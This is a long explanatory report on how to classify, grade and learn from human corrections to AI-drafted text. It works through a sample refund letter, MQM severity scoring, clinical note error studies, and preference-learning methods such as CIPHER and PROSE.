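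Chakrabarty and colleagues used a program to score how similar the old and new wording of each edit were, and counted every score above 0.6 as meaning-preserving. By this measure, 70% of the 6,468 edits that weren't deletions preserved the meaning. The researchers call the cut-off fuzzy, and one of their examples is a reason to distrust it. In the draft, a woman glances down a hallway and suddenly notices how quiet it is, while the edited version says only that it was "eerily quiet for a Tuesday evening". The pair scored 0.79, although the edit removed the glance and the sudden awareness. The 70% also leaves out about 1,570 deletions, some of which must have removed content.

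Were these edits necessary, or just the writers' taste? Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and they differed a lot. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. The passages they marked overlapped moderately, with an average precision of 0.57, but this fell to 0.23 when the category had to match as well. Two writers marked the same phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", for instance, and one called it a cliché while the other called it redundant. (Language models that searched the paragraphs for problems reached 0.46 and 0.21, so on categories they did nearly as well as the writers.)

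Writers did partly agree, however, about which result was better. Twelve of them ranked versions of paragraphs they had never seen, without knowing who had edited what. They put the version edited by a professional first 65% of the time and the untouched AI text last 60% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1. So an individual edit in LAMP is weak evidence that the draft needed that change, even though other professionals clearly judged the prose better after all the edits.

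*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) builds on LAMP to train models that judge and improve writing. The quality score of one paragraph printed in the paper rose from 3.3 to 7.0 out of 10 after editing. In LAMP, the editor who made the changes also gave both scores, so such a rise partly reflects the editor's opinion of their own work.

### When wording is substance

Changing "may" to "can" makes no difference to Dana, but it could matter in a contract. "The tenant may sublet the flat" gives permission. "The tenant can sublet the flat" probably does too, but the landlord's lawyer could argue that it only describes what is possible if the landlord agrees. Contracts also rely on consistent wording. If eleven clauses use "may" and the twelfth uses "can", a careful reader will look for a difference that nobody intended. Prieto Ramos lists unjustified inconsistency and departures from a genre's set phrases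 as their own categories of error, separate from accuracy and grammar. The label for correction B therefore depends on the type of document, so a log should store that type with the edit.

In medicine, much of the substance lies in hedges, which show how certain the writer is. Changing "the scan shows an infection" to "the scan suggests an infection" replaces only one verb, but it lets the patient know that the doctor is still unsure. A patient who reads the original may stop considering other causes. Tone can also affect what people do. "Please call us straight away" and "feel free to give us a call" both invite the patient to phone, but only the first is likely to get a call the same evening. Du and colleagues' definition of style includes tone and emotion, so an annotator could reasonably label changing the second phrase to the first as a style edit.

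Doctors who edit AI drafts tend to keep the pleasantries. This is harmless unless a reassurance gives a medical opinion, as "I'm sure it's nothing serious" does, so reassurances need particular care. Apologies can similarly have legal implications. "We are sorry this happened" expresses sympathy, but "we are sorry for our mistake" could be read as admitting fault. According to Prieto Ramos, even punctuation can be critical in a sensitive passage, and Smartling gives a missing negation in terms and conditions as an example of a critical error.

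Treating every hedge this way would be excessive, since deleting "I think" from a suggestion about lunch changes nothing important. A sensible default is to count changes in certainty, urgency, obligation or blame as substantive wherever the reader will act on them, and to let the editor overrule that classification with a click.

### Edits that do both

Many edits change style and substance together. In one LAMP paragraph, a writer replaced "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with "time to think of what to say", and added that the character "hadn't told them her boyfriend was black". The edit removes an overwrought phrase and introduces a fact that changes the scene. In business writing, an employee might replace "Our team will contact you shortly" with "I'll ring you on Tuesday". The new sentence is friendlier, but it also sets a day and makes one person responsible.

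Most research assigns each such edit to a single category. Du and colleagues assumed that each edit has one purpose, and the 2026 survey by Lan and colleagues lists this as a general weakness of the field. Part of the difficulty arises earlier, when software splits a revision into edits. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) notes that labelling studies usually assume the boundaries between edits are already known, and tests whether language models can group small neighbouring changes into meaningful units.

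Splitting an edit works in easy cases, such as D. "I'll ring you on Tuesday" is harder to split, because changing "our team" to "I" both makes the wording friendlier and creates a new commitment. For these edits, a log needs two yes-or-no fields, one for style and one for substance. The shop can then check the promise now and still count the edit later as evidence that this employee likes to write in the first person.

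### Sorting edits automatically

The simplest program lines up the two texts, lists the changes, and records features of each one, such as the number of words, whether a whole sentence appeared or disappeared, and whether the change touches a digit, a name, a negation or a verb like "must". Hand-written rules or a classifier trained on labelled examples then turn those features into a label. The size of a change is of some use. *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024), which used trained models to sort updates to news articles, found far more factual and narrative updates than stylistic ones among added sentences, and suggests that stylistic changes are usually smaller and more local. But C is tiny and A is the largest edit in Dana's letter, so a program that relied on size would get both wrong. According to Lan and colleagues' survey, feature-based models need little compute and are easy to interpret, but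 they have trouble with paraphrases and with changes whose meaning depends on context.

Similarity scores like the one used for LAMP would do no better on C. "You may return it within 60 days" and "You may return it within 30 days" share almost all their words, so a program with a cut-off of 0.6 would almost certainly classify the change as meaning-preserving.

A more principled method tests whether the draft and final entail each other. One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The survey gives the example of an editor who inserts "in 1949" into "She died from an illness". The longer sentence entails the shorter, but the shorter doesn't entail the longer, so the edit added information. A program can check this in four steps:

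1. Pair each sentence of the draft with its counterpart in the final, and fill in what words like "it" refer to.
2. Ask a model trained to recognise entailment whether the draft sentence entails the final one.
3. Ask the same question in the other direction.
4. If both answers are yes, label the edit stylistic. If only one is yes, the edit added or removed information. If neither is, the two sentences make different claims.

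Permission to return goods within 60 days includes permission to return them within 30, so in C the draft entails the final version but not the reverse, and the program correctly reports a change. It should also catch hedges, because "the drug helps" entails "the drug may help" but not the reverse. It works less well on text that doesn't state a fact, such as a greeting or a request to include the receipt, because such text is neither true nor false. The table gives the likely result for each correction in Dana's letter.

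| Correction | Features of the diff | Entailment in both directions | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: greeting | Seven words and a name changed, so perhaps substantive | The draft claims that the shop is "pleased", so possibly a false alarm | Stylistic |
| B: "may" to "can" | One small verb, so stylistic unless a rule covers such verbs | Each entails the other, so stylistic | Stylistic here, perhaps substantive in a contract |
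| C: 60 to 30 | A digit changed, so substantive | Holds in one direction only, so substantive | Substantive |
| D: promise to requirement | A whole sentence replaced, so substantive | Holds in neither direction, so substantive | Substantive |

The entailment test's accuracy on real business letters is unclear, so it is worth trying the test on a hundred hand-labelled edits before relying on it.

The third method is to have a language model label each edit, either after training on labelled examples or from instructions alone. Researchers usually score such models with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of true cases that the model finds) and has a maximum of 1. Liu and Litman report an F1 of 0.96 for a small model that separates surface from content changes, trained on essays by college students. However, many revisions to essays are easier to classify than a one-word correction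 such as C. In the schoolchildren's essays to which Liu and Litman applied the model, 93% of the content revisions added or deleted a whole sentence.

Results on IteraTeR are much worse. Du and colleagues trained a small model that reached an F1 of 0.80 on fluency and 0.69 on clarity, but only 0.53 on meaning changes and 0.13 on style. Its precision on meaning changes was 44% and its recall 69%. In 1,000 edits with the same mix as IteraTeR, 223 would change the meaning. The model would find about 154 of these, miss 69, and wrongly flag about 196 others. Newer and larger models did only a little better. Liu and Litman fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the average score over all labels stayed near 0.5, with 0.55 to 0.63 on meaning changes and 0 to 0.19 on style. The style scores were so low partly because the training data contained very few examples of style edits.

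Instructions alone can work better with a strong recent model. *WikiSTAR* (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort edits to scientific Wikipedia articles into eleven types. With one-sentence definitions, its average F1 was 0.69. The score rose to 0.82 when the researchers had the model first decide whether the edit was scientific and added warnings about common mistakes to the definitions. Even so, the model missed 23% to 31% of the edits that added new scientific information, depending on the subject area. It also did worse on added clarifications (0.66 to 0.74) than on removed information (0.85 to 0.88), which suggests that models, too, have trouble telling an explanation of a fact from a new fact.

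Older models could fail in a more dangerous way. In *Re3*, Llama 2 70B had low precision on clarity and low recall on facts and evidence. The most likely explanation is that it labeled factual corrections as clarity edits, where a shop would not look for them. Lan and colleagues also note in their survey that labels from large models cost more to produce and can vary between runs.

For the shop, a reasonable prompt would include the request, the returns policy, and the full sentence before and after the edit. It would instruct the model to decide first whether the edit would change what a customer believes, expects or does, and only then to classify the change. It would also include a few of the shop's own hard cases and allow "both" and "unclear" as answers. Fixed rules should send any change to a number, date, name, negation or promise to a person, even if the model labels it stylistic.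 When a log includes reasons for the edits, the prompt should include them too.

### The cost of a wrong label

If a system learns matters of taste as errors, it starts to correct text that was never wrong, as the systems in the first post-editing competition did. If it recorded correction A as an error, it would delete "We are pleased to inform you" from the letters of a colleague who likes the phrase. The shop's statistics would also become misleading, because a model that writes stiff greetings would appear to make as many mistakes as one that invents return periods. But people usually notice an unwanted change to their own letters and complain, so the damage is annoying and fairly short-lived.

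An error mistaken for a matter of taste is harder to detect. Suppose the system treats C as one employee's preference for "30". It might wait to see the edit several more times before applying it, which is sensible for greetings, or apply it only to that employee's letters. Everyone else would keep promising 60 days, and nobody would notice until a customer tried to return something on day 45.

For most business writing, it therefore makes sense to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors. With a classifier as weak as the one trained on IteraTeR, a person would have to clear 196 false alarms per 1,000 edits, which would take a little over an hour and a half at half a minute each. That lost time matters less than 69 missed changes of meaning if even a few of them concern money or medicine. A novelist would probably choose the opposite setting, because hardly anything in a novel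 can be wrong in the way a return period can, and the author would soon switch off an assistant that asked for confirmation of every altered detail.

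## Grading the severity of a correction

The severity of a correction depends on what the reader would have done after reading the draft, so grading it takes judgement, whereas a program can calculate edit distance from the draft and the final version.

In radiology, senior doctors revise the reports that trainees write. *Ranking Significant Discrepancies in Clinical Reports* (2020) notes that these revisions range from changes in style to a mass that the first reader missed, and that comparing surface wording is not enough to tell them apart. In an example from *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025), a report listed infection among several possible explanations for cloudy areas in the lungs, and a radiologist changed it to say that infection "is of concern". The change could well affect which tests a doctor orders, yet the two versions scored 0.82 on a similarity scale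 from 0 to 1.

### Error types, levels and weights

Translators have a well-developed system for grading errors, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which dates from 2014. The WMT conference adopted a version of it in 2021. An evaluator marks each error in a text and gives it a type, such as accuracy, terminology or style, and a severity level. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity by how much the error affects the text's usability, not by how many words are wrong. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual four levels and their default multipliers.

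| Level | Multiplier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A preferential change, or an error that is not the translator's fault |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is |
| Major | 5 | Serious effect on any of these, or an error in a highly visible or important place |
| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm |

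The neutral level mixes harm with blame. This makes sense for judging translators, but it can mislead anyone who uses the scale for a correction log. If the model wrote "60 days" because someone had given it an old returns policy, the error was not the model's fault, but Dana would still have received the same wrong promise. A log should grade the harm and record the cause in a separate field.

Each error type also has a weight, which is 1 unless an organisation changes it. A law firm might give accuracy a higher weight than style, and an advertising agency might do the reverse. The penalty for a text is

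penalty = Σ (n × s × w),

where the sum runs over every combination of error type and severity level, n is the number of errors of that type at that level, s is the level's multiplier and w is the type's weight. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of an online MQM tutorial, works through a text with three minor errors of one type, two major errors of a type with a weight of 2, and seven minor errors of another type. The penalty is (3 × 1 × 1) + (2 × 5 × 2) + (7 × 1 × 1) = 30. Two of the twelve errors account for two thirds of it.

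### Scoring the sample letter

Suppose the shop grades A as minor, because its style guide requires first names, and B as neutral, because "may" and "can" both give Dana permission. It grades C as critical because, if Dana posted her parcel on day 45, the shop would have to either refuse a refund it had promised in writing or break its own policy. It grades D as major, because she would have waited for a call that nobody had arranged and might have left out the receipt. With every type weight at 1, these grades give a penalty of 1 + 0 + 25 + 5 = 31. A trained evaluator might choose other grades.

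| Correction | Level | Penalty | Share of penalty | Word edits | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: greeting | Minor | 1 | 3% | 7 | 47% |
| B: "may" to "can" | Neutral | 0 | 0% | 1 | 7% |
| C: 60 to 30 days | Critical | 25 | 81% | 1 | 7% |
| D: promise to requirement | Major | 5 | 16% | 6 | 40% |

Ranking the corrections by their share of the penalty gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by their share of the edits. C makes up 81% of the penalty but 7% of the edits, and A makes up 3% of the penalty but 47% of the edits.

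To compare texts of different lengths, Lommel and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of words evaluated and usually multiply by 1,000:

penalty per 1,000 words = penalty × 1,000 / words.

Translators usually count the words of the source text. Dana's letter is not a translation, so the natural choice is to count the words of the draft. Its penalty of 31 points over 26 words comes to 31 × 1,000 / 26, or about 1,192 points per 1,000 words. The basic MQM quality score is 100 minus the penalty per 100 words, which gives the letter −19. That is absurd on a scale where 99 is a common pass mark, and it shows that the method is unsuitable for a single short letter. *Preliminary Stage*, from the same tutorial, warns against this kind of scoring for samples under 250 words and finds samples of 500 to 5,000 words better suited to it.

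The shop can reach that range by pooling letters. A hundred letters as long as Dana's contain 2,600 words. Suppose employees corrected 40 stiff greetings, 4 unfounded promises of contact and 1 wrong return period in them. The penalty is 40 + 20 + 25 = 85, or about 33 points per 1,000 words. In examples from Lommel and colleagues, a buyer of legal translations accepts up to 5 points per 1,000 words and a buyer of user-to-user technical help accepts up to 28, so the shop's drafts would fail even the looser standard. Scores from samples of very different lengths still aren't comparable, because readers lose patience as errors accumulate. One large buyer of translations would fail a single page for one major mistranslation, but seven pages for only three or four.

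### How much depends on the multipliers

The multipliers are conventions. Lommel and colleagues recommend steep, roughly exponential steps to reflect the increase in risk from level to level, but their 25 is a default that organisations can change, not a measurement of harm. If the shop lowered it to 10, the penalty for Dana's letter would fall from 31 to 16 and C's share from 81% to 63%, but the order of the four corrections would stay the same.

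In the hundred pooled letters, however, the order would change. With a multiplier of 25, the one wrong return period (25 points) outranks the four unfounded promises (20 points). With a multiplier of 10, it falls below them. The stiff greetings come first either way, with 40 points, which is a bigger problem than the choice between 25 and 10. In any sum of this kind, enough trivial errors will outweigh a dangerous one. Many organisations that use MQM avoid this by failing a text for a single critical error, whatever its total. The shop could likewise have a person look at every critical correction and use the totals only to rank the others. (Which grades justify a lasting rule is a separate decision.)

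Kim (2025) explains in *RUBRIC-MQM* that WMT's version of the scale has no critical level, counts a punctuation error as 0.1 and caps the penalty for a sentence at 25. Under those rules C could be no worse than major, so C and D would each count for 5 of the letter's 11 points. They would also count equally under the standard scale if a grader treated a wrong deadline for one cheap shirt as only a major error. That decision would reduce the letter's penalty by 20 points, whereas lowering the multiplier to 10 would reduce it by 15. How people assign the grades therefore matters at least as much as the numbers attached to them.

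### Severity scales in medicine

Doctors often grade an error by whether it would have changed a patient's treatment. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, compared the reports that trainee radiologists in Nottingham wrote overnight with the final reports from consultants the next morning. People wrote both versions, but the same comparison would work for an AI draft. The study used three grades:

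- **Minor:** a noteworthy finding that would not alter immediate treatment.
- **Significant:** a finding that could have influenced immediate treatment but was unlikely to lead to lasting harm.
- **Major:** a missed critical finding that would change treatment and might affect the patient's long-term outcome.

Consultants found discrepancies in trainees' reports on 144 of 993 scans (14.5%). Of these, 88 were minor, 38 significant and 18 major. The significant and major discrepancies, which might have changed the patient's treatment, affected 5.6% of all reports. In 45 of those 56 reports, the trainee had not mentioned the finding at all. A grader who checks only whether each sentence in a draft is true would miss these omissions.

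The researchers checked the patients' records two years later and found no documented harm, even from the major discrepancies. This is probably because the consultants corrected the errors quickly. The grades could still be right, since severity concerns what would have happened without the correction, but the patients' outcomes can't confirm them. One trainee assigned all the grades, so the study doesn't show whether another doctor would have agreed.

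The boundaries between grades also vary between hospitals. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* uses only two grades and counts a discrepancy as major if it changed the patient's management in any way, including by adding a test. A discrepancy that led to one extra scan would be "major" on that scale but probably only "significant" in Nottingham.

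*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who in 2024 tried software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinic note. The doctors rated errors by the harm they could do if nobody corrected them, from 0 for negligible risk to 5 for a potentially serious and imminent one. They assessed 356 of 7,545 notes, and 19 of the 356 (5.3%) contained an error graded 4 or 5. These errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and the omission of a scan that the doctor had discussed. Rating a note took a median of 38 seconds, so this kind of grading is practical, at least for a sample.

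The steps between severity levels in the study's overall score are too small. Each note started with four points, one for each kind of error, and lost 0.2 points per level of severity. An error at the highest level therefore lost a note only five times as many points as one at level 1, whereas MQM deducts 25 times as many for a critical error as for a minor one. A note with one error at the most dangerous level and no other faults would still score 3 out of 4, so it would not be among the 11 notes that Taylor and colleagues separately report as scoring below 3.

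Taylor and colleagues also recorded how much doctors edited, and the results for individual specialties suggest that heavy editing need not mean dangerous drafts. In the notes for which the software's vendor supplied figures, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. Yet all 26 of the specialists' rated notes got a perfect score, while the family doctors rated some of theirs as low as 1.8. This is not proof, because only three specialists took part and the editing figures and ratings may come from different notes. The researchers had not yet tested whether the notes that doctors edited most also had the worst errors.

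### The same error in a different document

*Preliminary Stage* points out that an error critical in one translation project may be minor or neutral in another. "60 days" would do little harm in a note to a colleague who knows the policy. In a letter to Dana it could lead to a dispute over one refund, and in a template the shop sends to 5,000 customers it could be very expensive. The correction is a single word in all three cases, so the diff doesn't show how severe the error is.

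The doctors in California graded errors in the context of a particular patient, and they gave mistakes in medication instructions every grade from 2 to 5. "Take for one month", where the doctor had said to continue under certain conditions, got a 2. An improper dose in the treatment plan got a 4. A false instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, got a 5. If a log gave every "medication error" the same grade, that grade would be wrong for most of these.

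A grader needs to know who will read the text, what they will do because of it, whether anyone is likely to notice the error before then, and how hard the consequences would be to undo. MQM's type weights capture some of this, since a shop can weight accuracy more heavily in letters to customers than in internal notes. But the same weight applies to every accuracy error in a document, even though a wrong return period matters much more than a wrong opening hour.

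Models may ignore the purpose of a text even when their instructions state it. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) examined translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of which were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators followed the instruction to give such translations a score of zero. Four language models with the same instruction consistently gave them high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. A model that grades the shop's letters could similarly approve a well-written letter that breaks a policy stated in the model's instructions.

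### How well people agree

Trained annotators agree only moderately on how severe errors are, and they also disagree about where the errors are. Almaghout and colleagues compared three independent rounds of annotation of the same translations, from English into German and from Chinese into English. When any overlap between two marked passages counted as a match, the annotators' F1 was 0.51. When the severity also had to match, it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. These lower figures partly reflect disagreement about where the errors are, because an annotator who overlooked an error could not grade it. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement between professional linguists who checked translations from English into Russian. One expert marked only about 65% of the errors that a colleague had graded as serious.

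*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to estimate roughly how often translators agree that something is an error but disagree about its severity. Professional translators reviewed texts with errors already marked, without being told who had marked them. They left 81% to 83% of their own earlier marks unchanged, but only 62% to 67% of a colleague's. They deleted 21% to 25% of the colleague's marks and changed the position, type or severity of another 12% to 13%. Of the colleague's marks that they accepted as errors, they therefore changed the severity of at most about one in six.

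That is better than the F1 scores suggest, but the translators could see the earlier grade, which probably influenced them. When Riley and colleagues added false "major" error marks to random words, the translators left 13% of the marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who left 79% unchanged.

The results are fairly encouraging for a correction log. Translators disagree most when finding faults, and the person who edited the letter has already done that, so graders only have to judge how much the fault matters. They should also be able to mark the edit as a mistake. *RADAR* (2026), a dataset of edits to radiology reports, has separate labels for whether a radiologist agreed with an edit and how severe it was. Without the first label, a wrong correction to a number in a letter could enter the log as a critical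 error by the model.

### How well models grade

Kim ran the clearest test of grading alone, showing GPT-4o the exact location of each error and asking only for its type and severity. In the main test, half the errors were major and half minor. The model matched the human severity label in 53% of cases. It called 64% of the errors major and 19% minor, and for the rest it gave no answer or denied that there was an error. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026), three older models were also too strict, reporting between 66 and 124 major errors for every 100 minor ones, compared with 24 to 28 for human annotators.

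Both studies got better grades by replacing the choice between "major" and "minor" with a numerical scale. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a severity from 1 to 5, counted only 4 and 5 as major, and added explanations and examples to the prompt. The share of errors it graded as major fell from 40% to 15%, below the human share of about 21%. In Kim's tests, describing each step of the scale raised the precision of "major" from 0.62 to about 0.76, but did not improve overall accuracy on the main set. The prompt evidently has a large effect on how severely a model grades, so the shop should compare the model's grades with people's before relying on them.

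More recent models come close to human annotators on major errors but remain weak on minor ones. On major errors, the four models that Almaghout and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 0.31 to 0.43 against human annotators, compared with 0.45 between humans. On minor errors they reached only 0.12 to 0.17, about half the human figure or less. This weakness is tolerable for a business that mainly wants to catch wrong deadlines, but it would matter more to someone who wants to learn a writer's style.

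The best results come from a system that Popov and colleagues built by combining the output of three models. It found 82% of the errors that an expert had graded as serious, compared with 65% for another expert. This figure includes errors that the system found but graded as less serious. When the system itself graded an error as serious, it matched one that an expert had also graded as serious 71% of the time, again compared with 65% for another expert. This is good evidence that current models can recognise a serious error about as reliably as a specialist can, at least in English–Russian translation, though it doesn't show how many serious errors the system found but graded too low. The researchers put the system's cost at roughly a twentieth of that of expert annotation.

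Adding more levels does not make the grades more reliable. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two models graded errors in other models' answers on a nine-level scale. Their agreement over 60,568 answers was only fair, with a kappa of 0.29 when the penalty for disagreement rose in proportion to the distance between the two grades, and 0.37 when large disagreements counted more heavily. The paper attributes the limited agreement partly to the number of levels. Four levels are probably enough for most offices, if each has a few examples from the office's own letters.

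The shop could let a model propose a grade for each substantive correction, based on the request, the policy and the type of document. A person would confirm every major or critical grade. The fixed rules that already send changed numbers, dates and promises to a person would catch many serious errors that the model graded too low. Once a month, two employees could grade the same 30 corrections without seeing each other's grades or the model's. When they disagree, the definition of the level usually needs another example.

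### What edit distance is good for

Edit distance has some advantages over grading corrections by severity. A program can calculate it with little computation for every text instead of a sample. Two programs that use the same unit and divisor will always produce the same number, while two graders may disagree. A training method can also use it as a quantity to reduce. Taylor and colleagues recommend combining it with doctors' ratings for long-term monitoring, and suggest watching for changes in the share of notes that doctors edit heavily or leave untouched. Because silent acceptance is ambiguous, a sudden rise in untouched notes would be a reason to audit some of them.

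The number of words edited is also a fair measure of the work that drafts create for the people who use them. An employee who replaces the same stiff greeting in 50 letters a day makes 350 word edits, even though the greeting would not have harmed any customer. Grading corrections by severity alone would leave that employee retyping greetings indefinitely. However, the word count omits the effort of checking. Changing "60" to "30" takes a second, but the employee may have spent two minutes looking up the policy first.

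Edit distance tracks harm more closely in some kinds of text than in others, depending on what people change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 appointments and found edits to language style in only 7.2%, compared with 40.0% for orders such as laboratory tests and 27.3% for prescriptions. When most edits concern facts, a heavily edited draft is more likely to have been dangerous. In customer letters, where greetings and tone probably account for much of the editing, edit distance is a much weaker sign of danger. The shop can store both measures with each correction, using edit distance to find the changes that would save its employees the most typing and severity to find the ones that would protect its customers.

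## Turning a correction into a general rule

When the employee replaced "We are pleased to inform you that" with "Hi Dana," they could have been following any of several rules. They might greet only Dana this way because she is a regular, greet every customer by first name, never open a letter formally, or just like letters to be brief. The employee's edits to later letters can show which rule is right if the rules would lead to different edits.

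| Possible rule | Employee opens a letter to Omar, another customer, with "Hi Omar," | Employee leaves "Dear Ms Reid" in a letter to a customer's lawyer | Employee opens with "Hi Priya," and makes the letter longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet Dana with "Hi" | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Greet customers by first name | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Never open formally | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
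| Be brief | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |

Only the rule about customers fits all three letters. The letter to the lawyer is the weakest evidence, because the employee may have left the formal greeting alone without reading it. But it is the only letter that counts against "never open formally", and a hundred more refund letters to customers wouldn't have counted against that rule. More cases make a preference more certain, but they show its limits only if they include different readers and tasks.

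A one-sentence reason can also show how widely a correction applies. "We use first names with customers" extends it to all customers, while "Dana has been coming here for years" does not. Other reasons leave more uncertainty. "Too stiff" suggests that the employee probably wasn't just trying to shorten the opening, but not whether they would find the same opening too stiff for a lawyer.

### How CIPHER infers a preference

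Gao and colleagues framed learning from edits as a repeated guessing game, which they call PRELUDE. In each round, a system guesses the user's preference and writes a draft that follows it. The user edits the draft, and the system's cost for the round is the edit distance. CIPHER is their method for making the guess, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. For the letter to Omar, it would work like this:

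1. Convert Omar's request and the material that comes with it into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
2. Find the past requests with the most similar vectors (one or five of them in the experiments) and retrieve the preference stored with each.
3. If there are several, have the language model combine them into one description, such as "friendly, first-name greeting, short sentences".
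4. Add the description to the prompt, with an instruction to follow it, and generate the draft.
5. Measure how much the employee edits the draft. If the edit distance is above a set tolerance, ask the model which preference best explains the edits, and store its answer with the vector. Otherwise, store the description that the draft already followed.

Gao and colleagues treat lightly edited drafts differently in the last step because a model that sees almost no edits would infer that the user has no preference. This is sensible, but it means the system treats an unedited draft as confirmation of whatever description it used. If CIPHER wrongly infers that the employee likes formal letters, and the employee is in a hurry and sends a formal draft without editing it, CIPHER stores the mistake again.

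CIPHER also assumes that all the edits to a text reflect a single preference. Given Dana's whole letter, it might store "casual greeting, 30-day return period, mention receipts" as the employee's style. A shop using CIPHER should therefore give it only the stylistic corrections.

### How well it worked

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries of five kinds of document, including news articles, encyclopedia pages and film reviews, and on emails written from four kinds of notes. For example, the simulated user wanted news retold as a story for young children and film reviews as questions and answers. The systems weren't given the kind of document, so they had to infer from the text which preference applied. The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs.

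| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, inferred from the early rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for all documents, inferred again each round from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same examples, with an instruction to infer a preference before writing | 40,747 | 24,292 |
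| CIPHER with five retrieved preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

With a different program for making the vectors, CIPHER's total for emails fell to 8,391, the 73% reduction that Gao and colleagues report. The last row gives the totals when the true preference is known. CIPHER closed about 37% of the gap between learning nothing and knowing the true preference for summaries, and its best version closed about 78% of the gap for emails.

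Summaries from the two methods that learned one preference for everything needed 35% and 20% more editing than summaries produced with no learning at all. The 35% is uncertain because that method's results varied widely between runs. Gao and colleagues suggest that applying a specific preference in the wrong place moves a draft further from what the user wants than applying none. On emails, the same methods reduced editing by 21% and 14%, probably because the email preferences were more alike.

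CIPHER's stored descriptions were often wrong or vague. Gao and colleagues counted a description as accurate if it resembled the true preference for that kind of document more than the preference for any other kind. On summaries, CIPHER with five retrieved preferences was accurate in 48% of rounds, against 20% for random guessing. On emails, the version with the lowest edit distance was accurate in only 36% of rounds, against 25% for guessing. A poor description can still save edits, since an instruction like "concise" suits almost any kind of document. Some descriptions also seem to have picked up traces of other preferences. For film reviews, the user wanted direct, concise questions and answers, but the description in round 199 included "whimsical clarity", and "whimsical" also appears in descriptions learned from paper abstracts.

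The shop's problem may be harder than this test. In the test, a film review has little in common with a paper abstract, so similar vectors usually lead to the right preference. But a letter to Dana and a letter to her lawyer about the same refund would contain nearly the same words, so CIPHER could easily retrieve "Hi Dana" for the lawyer. The shop would need to add the reader's role to the request before computing the vector, or state in the rule when it applies.

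### Testing an inferred preference

CIPHER infers each preference in one step and doesn't check it against other texts. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, added two checks. Their method, PROSE, writes a text from the inferred description, compares it with the user's own text and revises the description. It repeats this until the two texts match, the description stops changing or it reaches a limit on attempts. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and has a model score how strongly each relevant earlier text supports each part, from −2 to 2. It deletes parts with a low average score, which would remove a preference that came from a single odd letter.

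PROSE produced writing that was 33% better than CIPHER's, again with a language model acting as the user. Putting the user's own texts in the prompt as examples was a strong alternative, and adding PROSE to it improved the results by at most 9%.

However, PROSE learns from texts that people write from scratch. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose such texts because a draft influences the person who edits it. But *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) argues that requiring this is likely to worsen people's experience. A shop could avoid the problem by using letters that its employees wrote before it had a writing assistant.

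Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found faults in the PRELUDE test. Its simulated user accepts or rejects a draft as a whole, so a draft that meets 65% of a preference can score the same as a perfect one. Four of its five preferences for summaries also include "short", "brief" or "concise". *PREDICT* (2024) had made much the same criticisms, and noted that a preference such as "skillful foreshadowing" is too unclear to have much effect on the text. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.43 between the accuracy of an inferred preference and the edit distance it led to, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. In their own version of the test, where the user writes independently of the draft, the correlation was about zero. A fall in edit distance is therefore only moderate evidence that a system has found the right rule.

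### Deciding how long a correction should last

Some corrections apply only to the task at hand. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents, built at Huawei, that looks for corrections in a user's replies and sorts them into three classes.

| Class | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task-temporary | Stores nothing new, but may fix or delete a memory that wrongly kept a one-off instruction | "Skip the greeting this time, she only needs the address" |
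| Scenario-specific | Stores the correction with the conditions under which it applies | "Use surnames when we write to lawyers" |
| Long-term | Stores it as a lasting fact, preference or limit | "Never promise a phone call" |

In one case from Liang and colleagues, a user said that tea with one friend would be a relief but a big dinner felt impossible. She also worried that answering "maybe" to invitations made her seem flaky. The system stored an instruction, specific to messages to her friends, to present her need as a liking for flexible, low-pressure plans. Her general preference for such plans stayed unconditional. With the new memories, the model correctly predicted which of two invitations she would accept, after getting it wrong without them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single case can't establish a general gain, and they don't report how often the system chooses the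 right class.

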